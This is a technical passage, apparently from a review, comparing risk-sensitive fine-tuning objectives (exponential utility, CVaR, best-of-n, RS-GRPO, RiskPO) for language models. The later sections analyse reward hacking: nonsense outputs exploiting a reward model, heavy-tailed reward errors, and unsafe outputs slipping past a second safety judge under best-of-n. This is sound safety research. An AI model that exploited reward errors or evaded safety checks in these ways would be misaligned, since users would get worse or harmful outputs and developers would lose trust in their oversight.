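Under the exponential objective, the exponent increases by exp(θr)/(λM*) per point of reward, a rate that grows smoothly with the reward. Under upper-tail CVaR, the rate jumps from zero to 1/(λq) at the threshold. Both rates average 1/λ over the fine-tuned model's outputs. The table shows how much fine-tuning multiplies the probability of an output in the earlier example, where rewards are uniform between 0 and 10 and λ = 5.

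| Reward | Exponential tilting | Exponential utility, θ = 1 | Upper-tail CVaR, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1.55 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 2.86 | 2.91 |

The lack of a threshold is a problem when rewards have no upper limit. With Gaussian rewards, no distribution maximizes exponential utility minus a KL penalty, for any θ and λ. Suppose we move a share 1/m² of the outputs to rewards around m. The KL divergence never exceeds 1/(2σ²), however large m is, but the utility grows roughly like m − (2/θ) · log m. The objective therefore keeps improving as the group of outputs shrinks and its rewards rise. Upper-tail CVaR prevents this by fixing the size of the group at q.

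### Best-of-n sampling and filtering

Best-of-n sampling selects good outputs without any training. It draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the best. If rewards vary continuously, an output that scores higher than a share u of the base model's outputs becomes n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, so no output gains by more than a factor of n. Keeping only the top fraction q instead gives every kept output the same weight, 1/q. The KL divergences are

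- best-of-n: log n − (n − 1)/n
- top fraction q: log(1/q)

When n = 1/q, the largest weight is the same, but best-of-n has a lower divergence because its weights rise gradually. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the best-of-n formula with the exact divergence, which can level off as n grows. If a model gives a good answer half the time, for instance, the exact divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 for n = 16.

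The next table compares each method with the exponential tilt that has the same KL divergence, for Gaussian rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. "Best of ten" is the expected highest reward among ten outputs drawn from the resulting distribution.

| Method | KL divergence | Average | Average, equal-KL tilt | Best of ten | Best of ten, equal-KL tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
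| Top fifth | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.79 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Top 1% | 4.61 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The tilt gives the highest possible average reward. Best-of-n comes within 10% of it, and filtering does somewhat worse. The gaps are larger when only the best of ten attempts counts. Ten rounds of best-of-5 only find the best of 50 base outputs, whereas tilting raises the Gaussian's mean without narrowing its spread. The tilt's advantage would be smaller for rewards with a maximum, and it depends on training reaching the tilted distribution.

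Training directly for the expected best of k attempts gives weights of the same form as best-of-n. The slope of this objective's first variation with respect to reward is k · uᵏ⁻¹, where u is now the output's rank under the current model. The objective is smoother than CVaR and, unlike exponential utility, gives an extra point of reward a weight of at most k.

Denker and colleagues mention methods such as ReST and RAFT, which repeatedly generate outputs, rank them by reward and retrain the model on the top ones. If retraining were exact, two rounds of keeping the top fifth would leave the top 4% of the base model's outputs, and three rounds the top 0.8%. Further rounds would keep narrowing the outputs until only the very best remained. Denker and colleagues instead filter with importance weights, which lead to the exponential tilt.

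### Training on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies exponential utility to a search in which only the best solution found matters. Its method, TTT-Discover, continues training the language model gpt-oss-120b on one open problem. A run takes 50 training steps and costs about $500. Each step draws 512 attempts in eight groups of 64, and each group starts from a promising earlier solution.

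A fixed θ worked poorly because large values made early training unstable and small ones gave almost no signal once improvements became tiny. The method therefore sets θ separately for each group, raising it until the weights exp(θr), rescaled to sum to one, have a KL divergence of log 2 from equal weights. Keeping only the top half of the group, with equal weights, would give the same divergence, so the emphasis on the best attempts is fairly mild. A single exceptional attempt among 64 can get at most 31% of the weight. For roughly Gaussian rewards, θ is 1.18 divided by their standard deviation.

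*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on this method, states that a suitable θ exists unless all rewards in the group are equal. This is true only if fewer than half of the attempts tie for the best reward. If half or more tie, even an infinite θ spreads the weight equally over at least half the group. Yuksekgonul and colleagues restrict their method to continuous rewards, where such ties are rare.

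On a matrix-multiplication program for the H100 chip, TTT-Discover reached a runtime of 1,161 microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371, and the best of 25,600 attempts from the untrained model took 5,390. The method also improved an upper bound in a combinatorics problem that Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. There, best-of-25,600 alone had already beaten the old record with 0.380906. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the H100 search with parts removed:

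| Training objective | Attempts start from | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, adaptive θ | earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 2 | earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| Average reward | earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| No training | earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Exponential utility, adaptive θ | scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | scratch | 5,352 |

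Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference. The objective mattered a lot when the search built on them, and hardly at all when it didn't. Training on average reward barely improved on no training. Each row appears to be a single run, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that more tuning might help the weaker versions.

### Questions with pass/fail answers

For mathematics questions with a checkable answer, the usual measure of search is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a question with probability s, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A model that has a 50% chance of solving each question gets the same average reward as one that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. But the first model's pass@32 is almost 100%, while the second's is 50%.

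Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, modified GRPO, a standard method that samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. Their version, RS-GRPO, maximises the exponential utility of the answers to each question, averaged over questions. The update for each answer is proportional to its advantage:

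(1/θ) · ( exp(θr) / (group average of exp(θr)) − 1 )

With exponential tilting at θ = 2 and 16 answers per question, the only correct answer to a hard question has an advantage of 2.14, compared with 0.94 when training on average reward. The only wrong answer to an easy question has an advantage of −0.43 instead of −0.94. The absolute values of all 16 advantages add up to five times as much for the hard question as for the easy one, whereas training on average reward weights the two questions equally.

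The exact solutions with a KL penalty also favor hard questions. This table gives the pass rate after fine-tuning with λ = 0.5.

| Base pass rate | Average reward | Exponential utility, θ = 2 | pass@5 | Upper-tail CVaR, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 17% | 24% | 20% |
| 50% | 88% | 75% | 58% | 50% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 99% |

None of these solutions lowers the pass rate on any question, so none can lower pass@k, but training in practice can lower it. On six mathematics benchmarks, ordinary GRPO raised the average pass@1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 9.9% to 11.8% but cut its pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%. Exact exponential tilting would have raised both figures, so such losses come from the training process.

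Jiang and colleagues attribute the problem to the pretrained model, which concentrates on a few approaches, because the policy gradient has little effect on answers that the model rarely produces. In their example, a model chooses among 100 options and starts near one worth 0.6, while the best is worth 1.0. Training on average reward got stuck at 0.6, while exponential utility with θ of at least 4 reached 1.0. They also proved that one step of ordinary training can make the best option less likely, because a common option that is slightly better than average gains probability faster. A large enough θ prevents this, but raising it further slows learning. The example has no KL penalty, so always choosing the best option is optimal for every θ, and exponential utility helps only by changing how the model moves toward that optimum during training.

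The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 over the six benchmarks, with θ = 2 for RS-GRPO.

| Model (training data) | Base model | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (DeepMath) | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (DeepMath) | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (DAPO) | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (MATH) | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
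| Qwen3-4B-Base (MATH) | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

RS-GRPO improved pass@32 in every row, usually without a loss in pass@1. Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so a three-point difference on one of them is about one problem, but the gains are consistent across models, so the overall pattern is probably not due to chance. The method did not fully solve the problem of lost variety, because the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B still did better when the number of attempts was large.

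Two methods designed for pass@k had higher pass@32 than RS-GRPO in the second row, at 51.0% and 49.8%, but their pass@1 was about two points lower. Exponential utility is a compromise between the average and the best attempt, as in the table of exact solutions.

### RiskPO and the tail of hard questions

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also aims to improve exploration but emphasises the lower tail. This does not contradict RS-GRPO, which emphasises the best answers to each question, because RiskPO takes its tail across questions. Low scores there are meant to indicate hard questions rather than poor answers to easy ones. To improve on a hard question, the model has to find its rare correct answers, so both methods should favour exploration.

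A single answer is either right or wrong, so its scores have no graded tail. Ren and colleagues therefore group questions into bundles of five. The model writes ten answers to each question, and the algorithm randomly divides them into ten bundles with one answer per question. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5. The objective, mixed value-at-risk, weights the worst fifth of bundle scores by 1.5, the middle three fifths by 1 and the best fifth by 0. If the thresholds between these groups are at scores of 1 and 4, a bundle's first correct answer counts 1.5, the next three count 1 each, and the fifth counts 0.

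Ren and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RiskPO and reached an average pass@1 of 46.7% on six difficult mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, the next-best method. Three extra correct answers on two 30-question benchmarks account for 1.7 points of the 2.8-point lead over DAPO. On the four benchmarks where they plot pass@k for k = 1, 8 and 16, RiskPO scores higher than GRPO, and the gap widens as k increases. The RiskPO model also solved some questions that the GRPO model failed in all 16 attempts.

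The emphasis on hard questions probably doesn't explain these results, because the bundles mix questions at random. Let P be the probability that a random answer to a random question is correct. The five answers in a random bundle are five independent draws with success probability P, so the bundle's score follows a binomial distribution that depends only on P. A model that solves every question half the time has the same distribution of bundle scores as one that always solves half the questions and never solves the others. Any objective based on this distribution, whichever tail it weights, is therefore a function of P, the average pass rate, and its exact gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of average reward.

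Bundling does not give useful feedback on unsolved questions either. If all ten answers to a question are wrong, they provide no training signal in GRPO. In RiskPO, those answers get different advantages, but the differences depend only on the other questions in their bundles, so they are noise.

The choice of tail still affected the results. When Ren and colleagues emphasised the upper tail of bundle scores, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 52% to only 54%, compared with 56% for the lower tail, and the answers quickly became less varied. They explain this with a theorem that an update reduces variety when it favours answers that are already probable, and that mixed value-at-risk does this less than average reward. But the proof applies to a single answer with a continuous reward, not to random bundles of pass/fail answers.

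The difference more likely comes from details such as small batches and the clipping of large updates. RiskPO's advantages are never positive, so training only lowers the probability of sampled answers, by different amounts. In contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that variety collapsed quickly under a pass@k method whose advantages are never negative. Adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change the exact gradient, but it can affect training when updates are clipped and samples are few.

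A developer who wants the lower tail to consist of hard questions could bundle questions of similar difficulty, or estimate each question's pass rate and average the lowest ones. RS-GRPO needs neither step because exponential utility is a concave function of each question's pass rate. Raising a pass rate from 0% to 10% therefore counts more than raising it from 90% to 100%.

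## What happens when the reward is wrong?

Most rewards come from a learned model or a simulator, so some scores do not match the output's true quality. These errors matter most at the ends of the reward distribution, where scores are more likely to reflect a large error than they are in the middle, and a tail objective puts its weight on one of those ends. The exact solutions predict how much a wrong score can change the model, but researchers have tested very few of these predictions with CVaR training.

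### One score too high or too low

Suppose λ = 1, q = 0.2, and the reward of one rare output is one point too high or too low. Because the output is rare, the error hardly affects the threshold or Z, so it changes only that output's own exponent. The table shows how much this multiplies the output's odds against any other output if the true and wrong scores lie on the same side of t*.

| Objective | One point too high | One point too low |
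|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilting | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| Upper-tail CVaR, above t* | 148 | 0.007 |
| Upper-tail CVaR, below t* | 1 | 1 |
| Lower-tail CVaR, above t* | 1 | 1 |
| Lower-tail CVaR, below t* | 148 | 0.007 |

If the error moves an output across the threshold, only the part of the error on the steep side changes the exponent. Under the upper-tail objective, an output that should score 0.6 below t* but scores 0.4 above it gets an exponent of 2 instead of 0, so its odds rise by a factor of 7.4.

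The upper-tail objective therefore needs accurate scores for the best outputs, and the lower-tail objective needs them for the worst. Lower-tail training can also lose good outputs that are wrongly given low scores, such as unusual but attractive images. If an error moves such an output's score from just above the threshold to a point below it, the output becomes 148 times rarer. Overrating a bad output does less damage, because no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/Z, which was 5.3 in the earlier Gaussian example.

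### Harm that the reward does not register

A harmful answer can get a good score if the reward model wasn't trained on examples of that kind of harm. The method of Liu and colleagues uses the learned reward to identify the worst answers, so an answer like this may never enter the lower tail. Lower-tail training would then make the harmful answer more likely, because it moves probability from outputs below the threshold to all those above it.

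In the Gaussian example (mean 0, variance 2, λ = 1, q = 0.2), suppose a rare harmful output should get a reward of −3. The table shows how much fine-tuning multiplies the output's probability, depending on the reward it actually gets.

| Reward it gets | Exponential tilting | Lower-tail CVaR | Upper-tail CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (correct) | 0.018 | 0.000000001 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 0.80 |
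| 7 | 403 | 5.3 | 4,400 |

The lower-tail objective is by far the best at removing harmful output that gets a low reward. But if the harmful output scores 2, lower-tail training makes it about twice as common as tilting does. Lower-tail training does worse than tilting for scores between about 1.2 and 2.7. At higher scores, tilting increases the harm more than lower-tail training does.

### A rare fault with a very high score

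Suppose one base output in a million has a fault that gives it a very high reward. For example, it might be nonsense text that happens to exploit the reward model. The next table shows the share of faulty outputs after fine-tuning, again for the Gaussian example.

| Reward of the faulty outputs | Exponential tilting | Upper-tail CVaR | Lower-tail CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 15% | 0.0005% |
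| 12 | 6% | 20% | 0.0005% |
| 20 | 99% | 20% | 0.0005% |

The upper-tail solution goes wrong at much lower rewards, but the faulty share of its outputs stops rising at 20%, because only a fraction q of them can score above t*. This limit does little to help a user who looks only at the highest-scoring fifth, which is almost entirely faulty once the fault scores 12.

The 20% limit also holds only if the threshold accounts for the fault. In TFFT, Wang and colleagues calculate t* from 10,000 stored outputs, which have only a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million fault. If the threshold stayed at 5.28, its value without the fault, nearly all of the target distribution would be faulty outputs scoring 12.

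### When no best distribution exists

Very high rewards can also leave an objective without an optimum. As shown earlier, if the reward has an exponential upper tail with rate 1, tilting has an optimum only when λ is above 1, and the upper-tail objective has one only when λq is above 1.

The earlier conclusion that high rewards cannot prevent a lower-tail solution was too strong. It holds for any fixed threshold, but the threshold is also optimised. Suppose the rewards follow an exponential distribution with rate 1 and a model keeps only the base outputs that score at least s. These outputs make up a fraction exp(−s) of the base distribution, so the KL divergence is s, and the worst fifth of them averages more than s. The penalised objective therefore exceeds (1 − λ) · s, which grows without limit as s increases if λ is below 1. At λ = 1, the objective approaches but never reaches 0.22 as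 the threshold rises.

The lower-tail objective thus needs λ above 1, as tilting does. Above 1, a solution always exists because the lower-tail average never exceeds the ordinary average, so the objective cannot exceed the finite maximum for tilting. The two solutions still differ greatly near λ = 1. At λ = 1.1, tilting raises the average reward from 1 to 11, while the lower-tail solution makes no output more than 1.5 times as likely as before.

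These conditions matter only for unbounded rewards, since a bounded reward guarantees a solution for every λ.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls more slowly than any exponential. If rewards are heavy-tailed, none of the three penalised objectives has an optimum, whatever the value of λ. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can then reach any average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero by making extremely high rewards slightly more likely.

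For example, suppose the share of base outputs scoring above s is 1/s³ for any s above 1. Raising the share of outputs scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the share scoring above 100,000 to 0.01% also adds about 15, with a divergence of only 0.0024. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, almost none of this gain reflects better outputs.

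The same changes would add about 75 to the upper-tail average for q = 0.2, but almost nothing to the lower-tail average. For the lower-tail average to reach 1,000, at least 80% of outputs would have to score 1,000 or more, which requires a KL divergence of at least 16. Replacing the penalty with a fixed cap on the divergence would therefore protect the lower-tail objective but not the other two. These tail results are calculations that extend the work of Kwa and colleagues, who studied average reward and selection above a cutoff.

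They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, tilting with a smaller and smaller λ raises true quality without limit. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. A search found token sequences with unusually high rewards, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

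In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy-tailed rewards by raising each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of the answers but exaggerates extreme scores. They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on these rewards. Under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under a Rényi penalty, which penalizes outputs more heavily when they become many times more likely, the stronger model's score levelled off. The same pattern appeared when a model learned to produce token sequences that exploited a reward model directly.

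Part of this advantage may come from a stricter penalty, since all runs used a penalty weight of 1 and the Rényi divergences in the test are never smaller than the KL divergence for the same model. The form of the penalty also matters. The order-two Rényi solution has the same shape as the half-Pearson solution described earlier, in which probability ratios grow linearly with the exponent's reward term. With the half-Pearson penalty, λ = 1 and q = 0.2, a one-point error above the upper-tail threshold would add 5 to an output's probability ratio instead of multiplying it by 148.

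### Errors with ordinary tails

Even when reward errors have light tails, optimising the reward can fail if the errors depend on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a case where correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. In best-of-n sampling, increasing n then helps at first, but for large n the highest-scoring answer is usually wrong.

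The same reward can be good enough for one objective and ruin another. Suppose that half of the base answers are correct, with Gaussian scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. With λ = 1 and q = 0.2, the exact solutions give:

| Distribution | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 50% |
| Exponential tilting | 59% |
| Lower-tail CVaR | 66% |
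| Upper-tail CVaR | 40% |

Almost every answer in the highest-reward fifth of the upper-tail solution is wrong. Best-of-n sampling would start to have the same problem when n is about 7.

The evidence so far suggests that such reward models are fairly uncommon. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n on 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Failures in the upper tail were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate mathematics test with 256 answers per problem, hiding the question from one reward model lowered the best n from 64 to 4. By n = 256, accuracy was six percentage points below its peak.

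These tests are only a partial guide to upper-tail training. Best-of-n depends on the ranking of the answers, so a score far too high does no more harm than one just high enough to win. Under CVaR or tilting, the size of the error also matters. In addition, sampling 32 answers reaches only about the top 3% of the base distribution, while the upper-tail solution can favour outputs that the base model almost never produces.

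### Accuracy among the best outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chasing the Tail* that the result of ordinary fine-tuning depends largely on how accurate the reward is for the best responses. In their model, true quality is uniform between 0 and 1. If the reward model reverses the order of the best tenth of responses, then as λ shrinks, average true quality under tilting peaks at about 0.93 and then falls to 0.90. If it reverses the worst tenth instead, average true quality still approaches 1.

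For upper-tail CVaR the argument is even stronger, because scoring errors on outputs below t* have no effect unless they push an output above it. For lower-tail CVaR the argument is reversed, because the reward can rank the good outputs in any order as long as it separates them from the bad ones and scores the bad ones accurately.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tried to make the reward more accurate for the best responses. Their rewards were rubrics, lists of yes/no criteria that a language model checks, and they refined each rubric by asking what distinguishes two excellent responses. For health questions, the best refinement method raised the fine-tuned model's win rate against a stronger model from 22% to 34%, and its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, from 0.30 to 0.35. Quality also took longer to start falling during extended training.

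The experiment does not isolate the effect of reward accuracy on strong responses, because refinement raised agreement with the judge both on pairs of strong responses (from 40% to 48%) and on pairs of weak ones (from 66% to 70%). A slightly different method reached 49% on strong pairs but produced a lower win rate. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so the HealthBench gain is the more independent evidence.

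### Tests with CVaR training

The tests described so far used ordinary reward training or best-of-n selection. The closest test with CVaR training is Wang and colleagues' molecule experiment, where some chemically invalid structures had falsely low energies and therefore falsely high rewards. Wang and colleagues filtered these structures out of the reported averages but describe no such filter for the training reward.

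An upper-tail objective should lead to more exploitation of these errors than ordinary fine-tuning does, yet TFFT kept more molecules valid. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer samples contribute to its updates, so the model stays closer to the base model. Average validity was lower at very small tail fractions, which would fit the prediction of greater exploitation, but the runs varied too much to be sure. A direct test would count the invalid molecules that score above the threshold before and after training.

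The prediction that lower-tail training makes harmful or defective images more common when the reward overrates them comes from a calculation. The image experiment did not test it because it included no such images.

### Stronger penalties, ensembles and second judges

The most common reply is that a stronger KL penalty keeps the model where the reward is reliable. This works for light-tailed errors, but the best outputs improve less. With q = 0.2, the upper-tail objective needs λ = 5 to be no more sensitive to a one-point error than tilting is at λ = 1. In the Gaussian example, the best fifth of its outputs then averages 3.04, compared with 3.98 for tilting. The model also stays much closer to the base model, with a KL divergence of 0.11 instead of 1.00, but a developer who wanted exceptional outputs loses most of the gain.

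Limiting the reward to a fixed range is enough to handle heavy-tailed errors, but strengthening the KL penalty is not. Kwa and colleagues caution that such a limit can distort the goal when extreme values are real rather than errors. For instance, a trading program with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Averaging several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. If one of five models overrates an output by a point, the average is only 0.2 too high, and the upper-tail factor falls from 148 to 2.7. If all five make the same mistake, the factor is still 148. Ensembles also require more training. Another approach is to optimise against the worst plausible reward, but this can be too pessimistic. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026)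 trained a language model against the worst reward within a set distance of the learned one. Its best score from a separate evaluator was 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO. Minimising the worst-case shortfall from the best achievable model gave a score of 1.43.

A second judge that rejects unsafe outputs has a similar weakness. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives a toy example in which 1% of candidates are unsafe but pass the safety check, and the reward model's errors on them are unusually large. The share of accepted outputs that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% when the reward model picks the best of 8,192.

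The same arithmetic applies to training. A judge that catches 99% of faulty outputs makes them 100 times rarer in the base distribution. With λ = 1, tilting cancels this reduction if the remaining faulty outputs score 4.6 points too high. For outputs above the upper-tail threshold with q = 0.2, an error of 0.92 points is enough to cancel it.
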